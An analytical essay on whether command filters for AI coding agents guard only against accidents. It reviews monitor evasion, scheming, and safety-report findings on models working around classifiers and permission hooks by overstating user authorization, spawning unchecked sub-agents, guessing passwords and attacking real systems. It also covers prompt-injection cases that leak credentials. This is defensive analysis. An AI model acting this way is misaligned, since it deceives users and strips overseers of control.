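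A model can internally distinguish tests from ordinary use without writing about it. Whether the distinction affects behavior is less clear. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations toward the test side, models mentioned evaluation more often, so the signal can influence what a model writes. But they did not test whether it made the models act more safely. The six models were also much smaller than those behind leading coding agents, and benchmark questions may simply read differently from chat messages. The stated awareness rate of 9.6% is probably too low, but the true figure isn't necessarily anywhere near 55%.

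### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth

Evaluation awareness affects how much weight the evidence deserves. Google DeepMind has separately tested whether a model is able to use its knowledge against a safeguard. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used eleven challenges for situational awareness and four for stealth, which means getting around basic oversight.

In one of the awareness challenges, a setting limits how much text the agent can produce at a time, and the agent can finish its task only if it notices the limit and changes the setting. In one of the stealth challenges, the agent works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks its work and penalizes violations, so the agent gets the best score by working out when the checks are likely to catch it. The stealth challenge comes close to testing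 whether a model can use knowledge of how often anyone reads the logs.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. It performed much like the earlier Gemini 2.5 models and did worse on some tasks. Reviewers found transcripts in which the model clearly recognized that its environment was synthetic, but they found no case of it underperforming on purpose.

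By February 2026, results on situational awareness and stealth had diverged. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including one called "oversight frequency", but performed about as well as its predecessor on stealth. Its results on the other awareness challenges were inconsistent, so it stayed below the company's alert threshold.

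In April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made the combination of the two abilities a formal capability level. A model reaches it when, without further safeguards, the company can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from its own internal use, and add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if it judges that risk unacceptable.

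These thresholds are set for much more serious harm than a deleted directory. Google DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm through sabotage, a model needs only basic situational awareness but must match the best humans at stealth. Getting a command past a short denylist requires far less. A model below the alert threshold could therefore still defeat a simple command filter, so the threshold is no substitute for builders testing their own filters. The challenges also give the model its goal, so they provide no evidence of how often it would attempt anything similar unprompted.

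### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

A team that can't trust test results might rely more on watching the agent in real use. The agent's chain of thought is especially useful because it can show whether a second command was a correction or a workaround. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there, which makes this evidence weaker.

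OpenAI measured how well the models could control their reasoning by giving them arbitrary rules for it, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can follow a harmless rule like this may also be able to keep a revealing thought out of its reasoning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause of the increase and is fairly confident that it did not significantly train the models directly on the content of their reasoning.

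Most of the loss of incriminating information has a more benign cause, which is that Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and sometimes none, because it can do more without reasoning in writing. In several of OpenAI's tests, the difference between Astra and Sol largely disappeared when their reasoning was equally long. The difference persisted in a test about destructive actions, the category that matters most to users of command filters.

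OpenAI stresses that its findings on evading monitors come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. In some cases, however, Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor, which Sol did not do. This is the most worrying result for the accident-only assumption, because it suggests that knowledge of oversight sometimes changes the model's behavior even without an instruction to evade.

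Situational awareness probably has little effect on a command filter itself. Neither dcg nor Auto mode's classifier reads the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be recognizable from the actions alone. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of the difference to flaws in the tests. In a sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that saw both actions and reasoning caught almost every attempt.

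A team loses some of its ability to explain the commands that the filter blocks or misses. OpenAI notes that it can be hard to tell an honest mistake from subtle, deliberate misbehavior by looking at actions alone. A builder who checks the accident-only assumption by reading transcripts will therefore find more cases that fit either explanation.

The trend may continue. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, predicts that monitoring of written reasoning will very probably stop serving its present purpose within a year. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity, which would not depend on what the model writes.

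### How awareness can help a model respect limits

Situational awareness also prevents accidents. A more aware agent would less often mistake a shared database for a test copy. An agent that knows what a filter is for can propose `git stash` instead of trying `git reset --hard` and being refused. A new model that triggers fewer refusals than the old one may therefore be more careful, not just better at choosing commands that pass.

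OpenAI's workplace tests show how much telling a model about a limit can help. The tests involved messaging, web browsing and similar tasks, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. When Sol received a policy stating which actions needed the user's confirmation, its rate of harmful unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra had less room to improve, and its overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%.

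AISI's rewritten instructions for its simulated security test had a similar effect. According to OpenAI, the new instructions cut Astra's attacks on targets outside the exercise from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. Most of the original attacks therefore depended on the limit being unclear. A model looking for any chance to evade control would have had little reason to stop when the limit was made clearer, unless the new wording also made it suspect a test.

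That last possibility is hard to exclude because all of these results also come from tests. They still support telling an agent what it may not do, since clear limits appear to help a model that is willing to follow them. They are weaker evidence about a model that already knows the limit and wants the forbidden outcome anyway. Whether current models have such concealed goals is a separate question.

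Awareness helps only when the model is right about its circumstances. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems while stating that they were simulated, so a model can be more reckless in real use when it wrongly believes it is in a test. Labeling a disposable environment as disposable gives the agent useful information. But if the agent learns to expect such environments everywhere, it may treat a production database as another exercise and send the filter commands it would never have proposed had it believed the data was real.

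## Judging whether scheming is likely enough to matter

Most of the agents that got around a limit in 2026 were working on a task somebody had given them, and some openly described what they were doing. A scheming agent, by contrast, hides a goal that differs from the user's and can wait for a good opportunity to act.

### What scheming adds to a workaround

An agent's goal affects when it stops. An overeager agent that deletes a directory to fix a build has no reason to delete anything else once the build passes, and a clear instruction might have prevented the first deletion. Clearer instructions would do little to stop an agent pursuing its own goal, because it is knowingly acting against the user's wishes.

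A developer who sees that an agent has worked around the filter can restore the data and change the rules. If the agent hides the workaround, the developer goes on trusting the filter and may even give the agent more access.

A patient agent doesn't have to trigger any denials, so a limit on consecutive denials won't stop it. It doesn't need a long-term plan or memory between sessions either, because it could behave well in every session except the few where harm would serve its goal and nobody seemed likely to notice.

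If an agent is scheming, all three claims behind the accident-only assumption fail. The agent has aims the user would reject, plans around the filter from its first command, and has good reason to make its harmful actions look like ordinary work.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 gives an idea of what those actions might be. It lists eight routes from a misaligned model to a catastrophe, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, groups into pairs:

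- doing deliberately poor work on safety research, or sabotaging it
- planting weaknesses in code or in training data that would help a later misaligned model
- copying itself to outside computers, or running unnoticed inside the company
- undermining other AI developers, or the decisions of governments

A coding agent could follow the first two pairs using only file edits, test runs and commits. An ordinary software company faces smaller versions of the same problem, such as a subtle flaw in the code that checks passwords. A denylist has no pattern for a slightly wrong function, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request will find that the user asked for that function. If Anthropic halved auto mode's 17% miss rate, fewer overeager deletions would get through, but the flawed function would pass as easily as before.

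### What models have done in ordinary use

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. That statement described what it had observed up to then, and its later monitoring is consistent with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions during internal use. An intermediate version of the model that was accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

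The September findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 relate more directly to command filters. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or permission hooks that were broken, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Command filters also attach to Claude Code through hooks. In very rare cases, the model launched other agents with their permission checks disabled.

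For both models, Anthropic found such behavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and judged that it served the user's task rather than an independent goal. Through monitoring, Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions and no deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging).

A rate below 0.01% could still mean frequent events for a large team. If a completion is one response from the model and a developer's agents produce 1,000 responses a day, each developer would see at most one such event every ten days, and a team of 50 could see up to five a day. These events would be workarounds, however, and the figures contain almost no evidence of scheming.

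The overstated authorizations still matter, because an agent that misreports what the user allowed is deceiving somebody, even if it does so to finish the user's task. But agents can evidently conceal things without having a hidden goal, so a builder should not conclude that an agent was scheming from a misleading statement in a log alone.

### Why the assumption might last

Researchers draw on three kinds of evidence about scheming, and they answer different questions.

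| Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of ordinary use | Do models visibly act on goals of their own? |
| Models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave | What would such goals look like if training produced them? |
| Tests that instruct a model to act covertly | Could a model hide harmful actions if it tried? |

Only the monitoring is direct evidence of how often deployed models scheme. Anthropic uses the other two mainly to argue that its monitoring would have detected scheming.

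That argument goes back at least to October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed that summer. It put the risk that misaligned autonomous actions would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR published an independent review.

By August 2026, Anthropic had not seen severe, widespread misalignment in its earlier models, and it was training newer ones in similar ways. It thought a model was highly unlikely to behave well throughout training and then misbehave in deployment without any earlier sign. Its researchers had also trained models that were misaligned across a wide range of situations, but their misbehavior was not subtle. Anthropic inferred that misalignment on that scale was unlikely to arise without deliberate training and would be easy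 to detect if it did.

The last inference is the weakest. Researchers who deliberately produce bad behavior to study it will tend to produce behavior they can see. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic became less confident in this part of the argument after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The finding that cheating in training can spread into sabotage is also some reason to doubt that misalignment needs a deliberate cause.

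More capable models may also make fewer mistakes. Anthropic saw fewer reckless actions from Mythos 5.1 in internal work than from its predecessors, and in the largest group of remaining problems, the model destroyed its own work. The model was also less likely to ignore explicit constraints. Anthropic attributes part of this improvement to stronger internal controls on destructive tools, so a team without them might see a smaller improvement.

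Fewer mistakes would reduce the harm from agents but would not necessarily make the accident-only assumption more accurate. To take invented numbers, suppose a team's agents propose 1,000 dangerous commands by accident for every one they propose deliberately. If a better model cuts the accidents to 100 but still proposes the one deliberate command, the total number of dangerous commands falls by about 90%, but the share made up of deliberate commands, which an accident filter was not built to stop, rises from about 0.1% to 1%.

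In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, Claude devised repairs for alignment failures. This is another reason for optimism, since developers may be able to fix known failures faster as models improve. But the researchers had to know what the failure was before Claude could work on it. With a scheming model, finding the failure is likely to be the hard part, and a good repair method wouldn't make that easier, though it would make early detection more valuable.

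### What moved Anthropic's rating from "very low" to "low"

People who expect the accident-only assumption to erode can point to Anthropic's risk rating, which rose in the summer of 2026. But the rating covers only misaligned actions by a model that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive systems, and only when those actions could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model that deleted a customer's database out of spite would be scheming, but the loss would hardly affect the rating.

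The sequence of ratings helps to show what changed.

| Date | Models | Rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model | Low |
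| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

In April, Anthropic warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It had rated the risk from Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, as "very low", and it then raised the rating to "low" although the model had not changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the Risk Report appeared on 14 August but covered only the period up to 15 July, before Opus 5 came out.

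A stronger tendency to misbehave, a greater ability to hide misbehavior, or less confidence in the assessment could have raised the rating. Anthropic attributes the change to less confidence. After disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, the company was less certain of its own analysis, although it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

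The evidence on models' tendency to scheme is mixed but not alarming. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5, which matters to anyone whose agent takes instructions from other agents. Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure than recent models, because it more often followed instructions to say something false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

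Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at scheming undetected. Anthropic measures this ability partly with LinuxArena, which counts how often a model completes a covert side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview, but it did no better on a similar test, SHADE-Arena.

Anthropic has since moved to a stronger monitor, so it also tested each model against the monitor in use at the time of that model's release. Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% of attempts against the older monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 13.9% of attempts against the newer one when it could reason in writing first, and in 22% when it could not. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly more capable of undermining oversight than Mythos Preview was at its release.

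That conclusion is reasonable for a company that can replace its monitor whenever its models improve. It doesn't apply well to a team that installed a denylist two years ago and has changed only the model since, because the more capable model is still checked by the old denylist.

Anthropic expresses its ratings in words, so readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold. A builder can conclude that Anthropic is less sure of its assessment than before, but not that its models scheme more.

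In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. That is evidence about how the model tends to behave, though not clearly about scheming. An agent can exceed its scope to finish a task, as many of the agents in the 2026 incidents did, so the failure fits recklessness at least as well as a hidden goal.

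The case counts against steady improvement from one release to the next, since OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its scope. It also shows that a developer's tests can stop a model before it reaches customers, which is somewhat reassuring for filter builders, provided the model doesn't hide its bad behavior during the tests.

### How much "we have not seen it" proves

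The case for continued trust depends heavily on the absence of detected scheming. How much this absence proves depends on how likely the developer would have been to detect it. If π is the probability that a model schemes before anyone looks for evidence, and D is the probability that testing and monitoring would have revealed it, then after a search that finds nothing the probability is

π(1 − D) / (π(1 − D) + 1 − π)

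Suppose the prior probability π is 5%, an invented figure. If the detection probability D is 90%, a clean record lowers the probability of scheming to about 0.5%. If D is 30%, the same record lowers it only to about 3.6%. Two people with the same prior and the same reports can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of seven because they disagree about D.

Anthropic's argument for a high D begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Many of the argument's other claims depend on this one. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the claim is probably true for now but expects it to become less true over time. He also points out that the evidence comes from evaluations. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognize an evaluation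 and hide them.

Anthropic acknowledges elevated evaluation awareness in Opus 5. It responded by basing its audits on real sessions, company code and real sandboxes, and it thinks awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. Mowshowitz replies that awareness would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. This objection is hard to answer because behaving well under observation is part of scheming, so a test that measures recklessness adequately could still reveal almost nothing about scheming.

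Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across many kinds of input, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under particular conditions. The company is more confident that it would notice the pervasive kind. Mowshowitz notes that the condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is training or testing it. A patient schemer would be context-dependent in this way, so Anthropic's greater confidence does not extend to the case that should most worry someone building a command filter.

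Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that many of its attempts would be visible to monitors, and that detecting one would let the company respond. If monitors independently catch each attempt with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. With d at 30%, this is 97% for ten attempts but only 30% for one, so the argument is much stronger for a model that keeps trying than for one that waits for a single good opportunity.

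Detection also requires somebody to recognize the attempt as scheming. Mowshowitz doubts that it would look different from the misbehavior that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If a schemer's first attempt failed, a reviewer could easily take it for another workaround, because it would probably also have some connection to the user's task. Overeagerness is usually the correct explanation for workarounds, but reviewers' habit of assuming it lowers D.

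There is direct evidence that a developer can miss even open misbehavior. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest of the company's evaluation incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

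The incidents happened in an outside company's test environment, so the delay is weaker evidence about Anthropic's monitoring of internal use. The models also did not try to hide what they were doing. Still, three months is a long time to overlook a break-in that a model recorded in its own transcript. A team that never reads its agents' logs should assume a D close to zero for its own deployment.

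### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. One is whether current models can hide harmful work from a good monitor, which researchers can keep measuring. Another is whether good behavior on everyday tasks predicts good behavior in rare situations where a model has much to gain. OpenAI relied partly on its simulation of internal coding tasks when it called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, rejects this kind of inference, whether OpenAI or Anthropic makes it.

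The commentary is right that such a simulation can't rule out hidden goals. But behavior on everyday coding tasks is most of what matters when deciding how to filter shell commands, and the simulation measures that behavior fairly well. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how a model can score better on alignment evaluations while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. In the formula, this means the observed record improves while D falls.

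Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Mowshowitz objects to many of Anthropic's arguments but agrees with its rating. Even if he accepted all of them, he would still choose "low" over "very low", because the whole analysis could be wrong. The two sides disagree more about how much proof a developer should have before relying on a model than about the size of the risk today.

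*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier "very low" verdict, is similarly limited. It claims that some of the conclusions were more confident than the methods justified, but not that the model was unsafe. A reader could accept this and keep using the model with an accident-only filter, having decided that a small, poorly measured risk is tolerable.

People also disagree about which harms should count. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. But according to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares, a longtime AI safety researcher, has pointed out that an AI could create a misaligned system through carelessness, for instance by starting other agents sloppily. Mythos 5.1 has launched agents without permission checks, which shows how this could happen in a coding session. The first agent may aim only to finish the task, but no permission check covers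 the second agent, so the second agent's aims and mistakes matter as much as the first's.

How much a team could lose may matter more than the exact probability of scheming. Suppose, using invented figures, that a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a team serious harm, and that a safeguard that would prevent the harm costs $1,000 per year. The safeguard is worth buying for a payment company that could lose $20 million, since its expected loss is $20,000 a year, but not for a hobbyist who could lose $5,000 of work, whose expected loss is $5 a year.

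If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the hobbyist's expected loss is still at most $50 and the company's at least $2,000, so neither decision changes. The probability matters more to teams between these extremes. For a team with $1 million at stake, the expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard if the probability is 1 in 1,000. Such a team has the most reason to follow the dispute over how well developers can detect scheming.

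## Judging whether the filter creates false assurance

A filter creates false assurance when users trust it more than its performance supports and take more risk as a result. For example, a team can end up worse off if people supervise the agent less because of the filter, even if the filter makes each command safer. False assurance depends on how people behave as well as on the model, so even a perfect measurement of the miss rate would not reveal it.

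### From a blocked command to a riskier habit

A developer might run an agent in a container, approve every command by hand, and then install a denylist. In the first week, the denylist blocks a hard reset that would have erased an afternoon's work. The developer is impressed, starts skimming the approval prompts, and turns them off a month later. The developer also stops using the container, because it made a test database awkward to reach. Then the agent reads a web page with planted instructions to send out the database password, and the denylist has no rule against that.

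The argument that filters create false assurance is a chain of four steps like these, and each step needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks visible mistakes | Blocks and misses from real sessions, checked against what the user had authorized |
| Users trust it more | Users' beliefs about what it stops, compared with what it does stop |
| Users remove approval or isolation | Settings and logs from before and after installation, with a comparison group |
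| Harm outside the threat model becomes more likely | Incidents sorted by cause and counted per team, not just per command |

Engineers can easily trust a filter more than its performance warrants, because they see a message when it blocks a command but usually get no sign when it misses one. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An engineer who saw that would rightly think well of the classifier, but would learn nothing about the commands it lets through.

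### How much extra use cancels the benefit

Suppose a filter stops 83% of accidents, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test on overeager actions. Each unsupervised action then carries 17% of its former risk. If the user runs k times as many unsupervised actions, all as risky as before, expected harm is 0.17k times the old level. It exceeds the old level once k is greater than

1 / 0.17 ≈ 5.9

Someone who used to leave an agent alone for one hour a day and now leaves it for seven should therefore expect more accidents than before. The 83% is based on only 52 cases, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 3 to 11.

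The threshold falls if some harm lies outside the filter's threat model. Let b be the expected harm per action that the filter cannot stop, as a multiple of the accident harm per action without a filter. Total harm rises when

k > (1 + b) / (0.17 + b)

| Harm the filter cannot stop, relative to accidents | Increase in unsupervised actions that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 times |
| One tenth as large | 4.1 times |
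| Half as large | 2.2 times |
| Equally large | 1.7 times |

A builder who knows only how well the filter stops accidents can't tell which row applies. Users may also give the agent production credentials. If that makes each action twice as dangerous, the threshold in every row is halved.

The calculation assumes that nobody was checking commands before. If a reviewer used to catch a share h of accidents, the threshold for replacing that reviewer with the filter is (1 − h)/0.17, not counting harm the filter can't stop. For a reviewer who caught 90%, the threshold is about 0.6, so the switch increases harm even if the agent does no more work than before. Anthropic's paid testers caught a much smaller share. They let through 910 of the planted commands and auto mode let through 116, so the threshold for replacing reviewers like them is 910/116, or nearly 8.

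A team that runs six times as many actions presumably gets more done, so harm per finished task might fall while total harm rises. That trade is reasonable if the harm is lost work that somebody can redo, but bad if a single incident could expose every customer's data.

### Whether filters make people drop other safeguards

Users do remove approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that 5% had allowed any shell command and another 43% had allowed an entire language interpreter, which is nearly as permissive. It also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

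These figures don't show that a filter caused the change. They date from before auto mode was the default, and fatigue explains them even if users didn't believe a safeguard was protecting them. If these users would have stopped reading prompts anyway, the filter didn't cause them to stop.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising by interrupting the agent when needed instead of approving each action. Anthropic doubts that this will scale, because it relies on users noticing that the agent has gone off track, which gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands or work in groups.

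The purpose of auto mode is better evidence, because the filter is partly intended to reduce supervision. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave models running for hours, and one customer, Nuro, uses it for research agents that work overnight. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so people have one less reason to look at the session.

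How much unsupervised work auto mode adds is unclear. At companies that adopted it, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. If unsupervised actions rose by the same proportion, k would be 1.25, below every threshold in the table. But an agent can run many more commands for each finished change, and the early adopters may already have been more productive. The number of commands per developer that nobody reads would be a more useful measure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include it.

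Sandboxes also lead people to stop approving each command. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This is less worrying than relying on a filter instead of a sandbox. The operating system still limits every command, including those no designer foresaw, so a team can work out the worst case in advance, which it couldn't do with only a filter.

A team can measure whether the filter makes its developers less careful. Before introducing it, the team would record how many commands run with nobody watching, what share of sessions use a sandbox, and which credentials the agent can read. It would then give the filter to a randomly chosen half of its developers and compare the two groups on these measures after a month or two. The group without the filter shows how much supervision would have declined anyway.

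### The dispute over the safety-net plugin

Programmers argued about much of this on the discussion site Hacker News at the end of 2025, when kenryu (2025) presented the plugin now called CC Safety Net in *A Claude Code plugin that catch destructive Git and filesystem commands*. The commenter TheDong called it "a solution at the wrong layer", arguing that Claude Code is good at running things in unusual ways, so a list of forbidden commands will always have gaps. TheDong preferred a container holding only the project's code, plus frequent commits pushed to a place the agent can't reach. Several other commenters already worked this way, and one struggled to understand why it wasn't common practice.

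TheDong also claimed that an agent that keeps getting blocked starts doing strange things and becomes more likely to cause serious damage. This is a harsher criticism than the one about false assurance, because it would apply even if the user's habits never changed. The claim fits the evidence that impossible tasks encourage workarounds, but nobody in the thread offered a measurement.

Another commenter, kevinday, described an agent that wrongly concluded that a database was corrupt. It kept trying to delete the database file after kevinday confirmed it was fine, and eventually succeeded through a routine command that kevinday had approved for another purpose. Human approval failed in this case, so the warning applies to it as well as to filters.

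Others saw some use in filtering. The commenter roywiggins suggested that a block should switch off automatic approval until the user returns, so that the agent can't keep trying, but added that a disposable container would still be better. Another, ramoz, had built a similar tool and described it as an early warning system at best when used for security. One participant had generated more than 150,000 lines of code with AI and never seen a destructive command, while others had lost files. Both experiences are credible, since accidents are rare enough that many users won't have had one yet. Those users may easily overrate whatever safeguard they have installed.

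The containers weren't perfect either. During the discussion, one container user realized that the setup left the agent a possible way back to the host machine.

The thread contains no reply from kenryu, and the closest thing to an answer is the plugin's current documentation. According to *CC Safety Net*, the plugin "is not a sandbox" and does not contain processes, set file permissions or watch outgoing network traffic. This is consistent with the critics' main technical point, though the documentation still presents the plugin as worth having. But the same paragraph also states that wrapping a command or reordering its options does not hide it, which a reader could take as a claim about deliberate evasion. The package had about 148,000 monthly downloads in November 2026. Automated installations probably inflate that number, but many people may be relying on their own reading of that paragraph.

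Later research supports the critics on the gaps in denylists. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 denylists from public GitHub projects and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were incomplete, depending on which of seven file operations they tried to block. A list counted as incomplete if even one available command could do what the list was meant to prevent. Closing the gaps would require adding an average of 54 commands for deletion and 217 for reading files. The true numbers are probably higher, because the study's tool, ShellSieve, confirmed each gap by running the command but could have missed others.

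Chen and Lin conclude that an incomplete denylist gives no effective protection. This is fair under their threat model, in which an attacker knows the list and controls what the agent proposes. It is too strong for accidents, which happen regardless of what the list omits. The study counts the gaps in each list but doesn't measure how often agents hit them in ordinary work.

For most of the seven operations, the commands missing from denylists tend to be less popular ones, which an agent is presumably less likely to use by mistake. But popularity made almost no difference for deletion, so a denylist's owner can't assume that only obscure deletion commands get past it. An owner who infers that the list would stop an attack because it has stopped several mistakes has false assurance.

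### Auto mode as the default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode began as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and became available to all users on July 10. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic initially left it optional for Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through cloud providers, to give administrators time to review the change. It is now the default for interactive sessions for these groups too, except at organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

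Now that auto mode is the default, someone who installs Claude Code may not know that a classifier is making the decisions. People who turn it on themselves have at least considered the alternative.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends it for tasks where the user trusts the general direction. In its account of how it contains Claude, the company writes that model-based protection will never be 100% effective and can't stand alone.

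Not everyone will see those warnings. The first time a terminal session starts in auto mode by default, Claude Code shows one notice, which links to the page containing the warning. Users may also have heard Cat Wu of Anthropic say at a conference in July, about the company's work on auto mode, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". A developer who remembers that remark and never follows the link will see the filter very differently from one who reads the documentation.

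Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how many users read or understood the warning. It does report that most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command shown to them, so a warning one click away probably changes few decisions. The comparison is only suggestive, since people may read more carefully when choosing a tool than when a prompt interrupts their work.

A builder can test whether users understand the filter by asking them which of ten events it would stop. The list might include a deletion with the usual command, a harmful edit to a source file and a leak caused by a malicious web page. If users on average expect the filter to stop eight and it would stop only five, the label has failed, even if every word is accurate.

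### Prompt injection as a present exception

The accident-only assumption is already false for any agent that reads text from strangers, whatever the model's own goals, because an attacker can plant instructions in that text that are designed to get past the filter. Web pages, public bug reports and third-party package documentation can carry such instructions, so few coding agents avoid the problem entirely. Willison treats accidents and prompt injection as separate safety problems and worries more about injection.

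NanoClaw connects an agent to chat platforms where anyone can type. Its *Security model* assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed, and aims to leave a compromised agent with nothing to steal and no way to send data out.

Models have become much harder for attackers to redirect. On one benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but after 100 adaptive attempts the rate was 5% to 6%. A low rate per attempt is less reassuring for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can refine a failed attempt and try again.

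The perfect result for auto mode in Trajectory Labs' test also needs some care. The 720 attempts on each model consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and repeats of one scenario aren't independent evidence. If only the scenarios count, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%

at the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The testers had also optimized the attacks against Opus 4.7, which was not among the models they tested, so none of the tested models faced an attack designed for it.

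Three weeks after Anthropic published that 0% result, a security researcher reported an attack that made Claude Code run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts in auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The samples were tiny. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three successes in five runs for the main version, which is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% would be far too high for anyone who relies on the filter to stop attackers.

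Both results can be correct because they concern different kinds of attack. In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that the attack wasn't classic prompt injection, since a misleading environment was enough and the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. In a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode, which had let the damage start, blocked the cleanup command.

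Anthropic told the researcher that the behavior was working as designed. Crosley considers this reply more useful than the attack itself because it shows that security has to rest on isolation and network controls, while most developers had been trusting auto mode. The argument that the filter creates false assurance depends on this claim that users trust it too much. Crosley states the claim as fact. It is plausible, but establishing it would take a survey of developers.

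An attacker can also act through the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt with a hidden request to send out cloud credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that checks whether the user asked for an action has little basis for blocking this one, because the request was in the user's own prompt. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, such as keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing request.

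Outside researchers reported another case to Anthropic, in which data left a sandboxed product through a destination that the sandbox had to allow. The advice to "just use a container" can therefore also create false assurance if nobody checks what the container can still reach.

### What an honest label is worth

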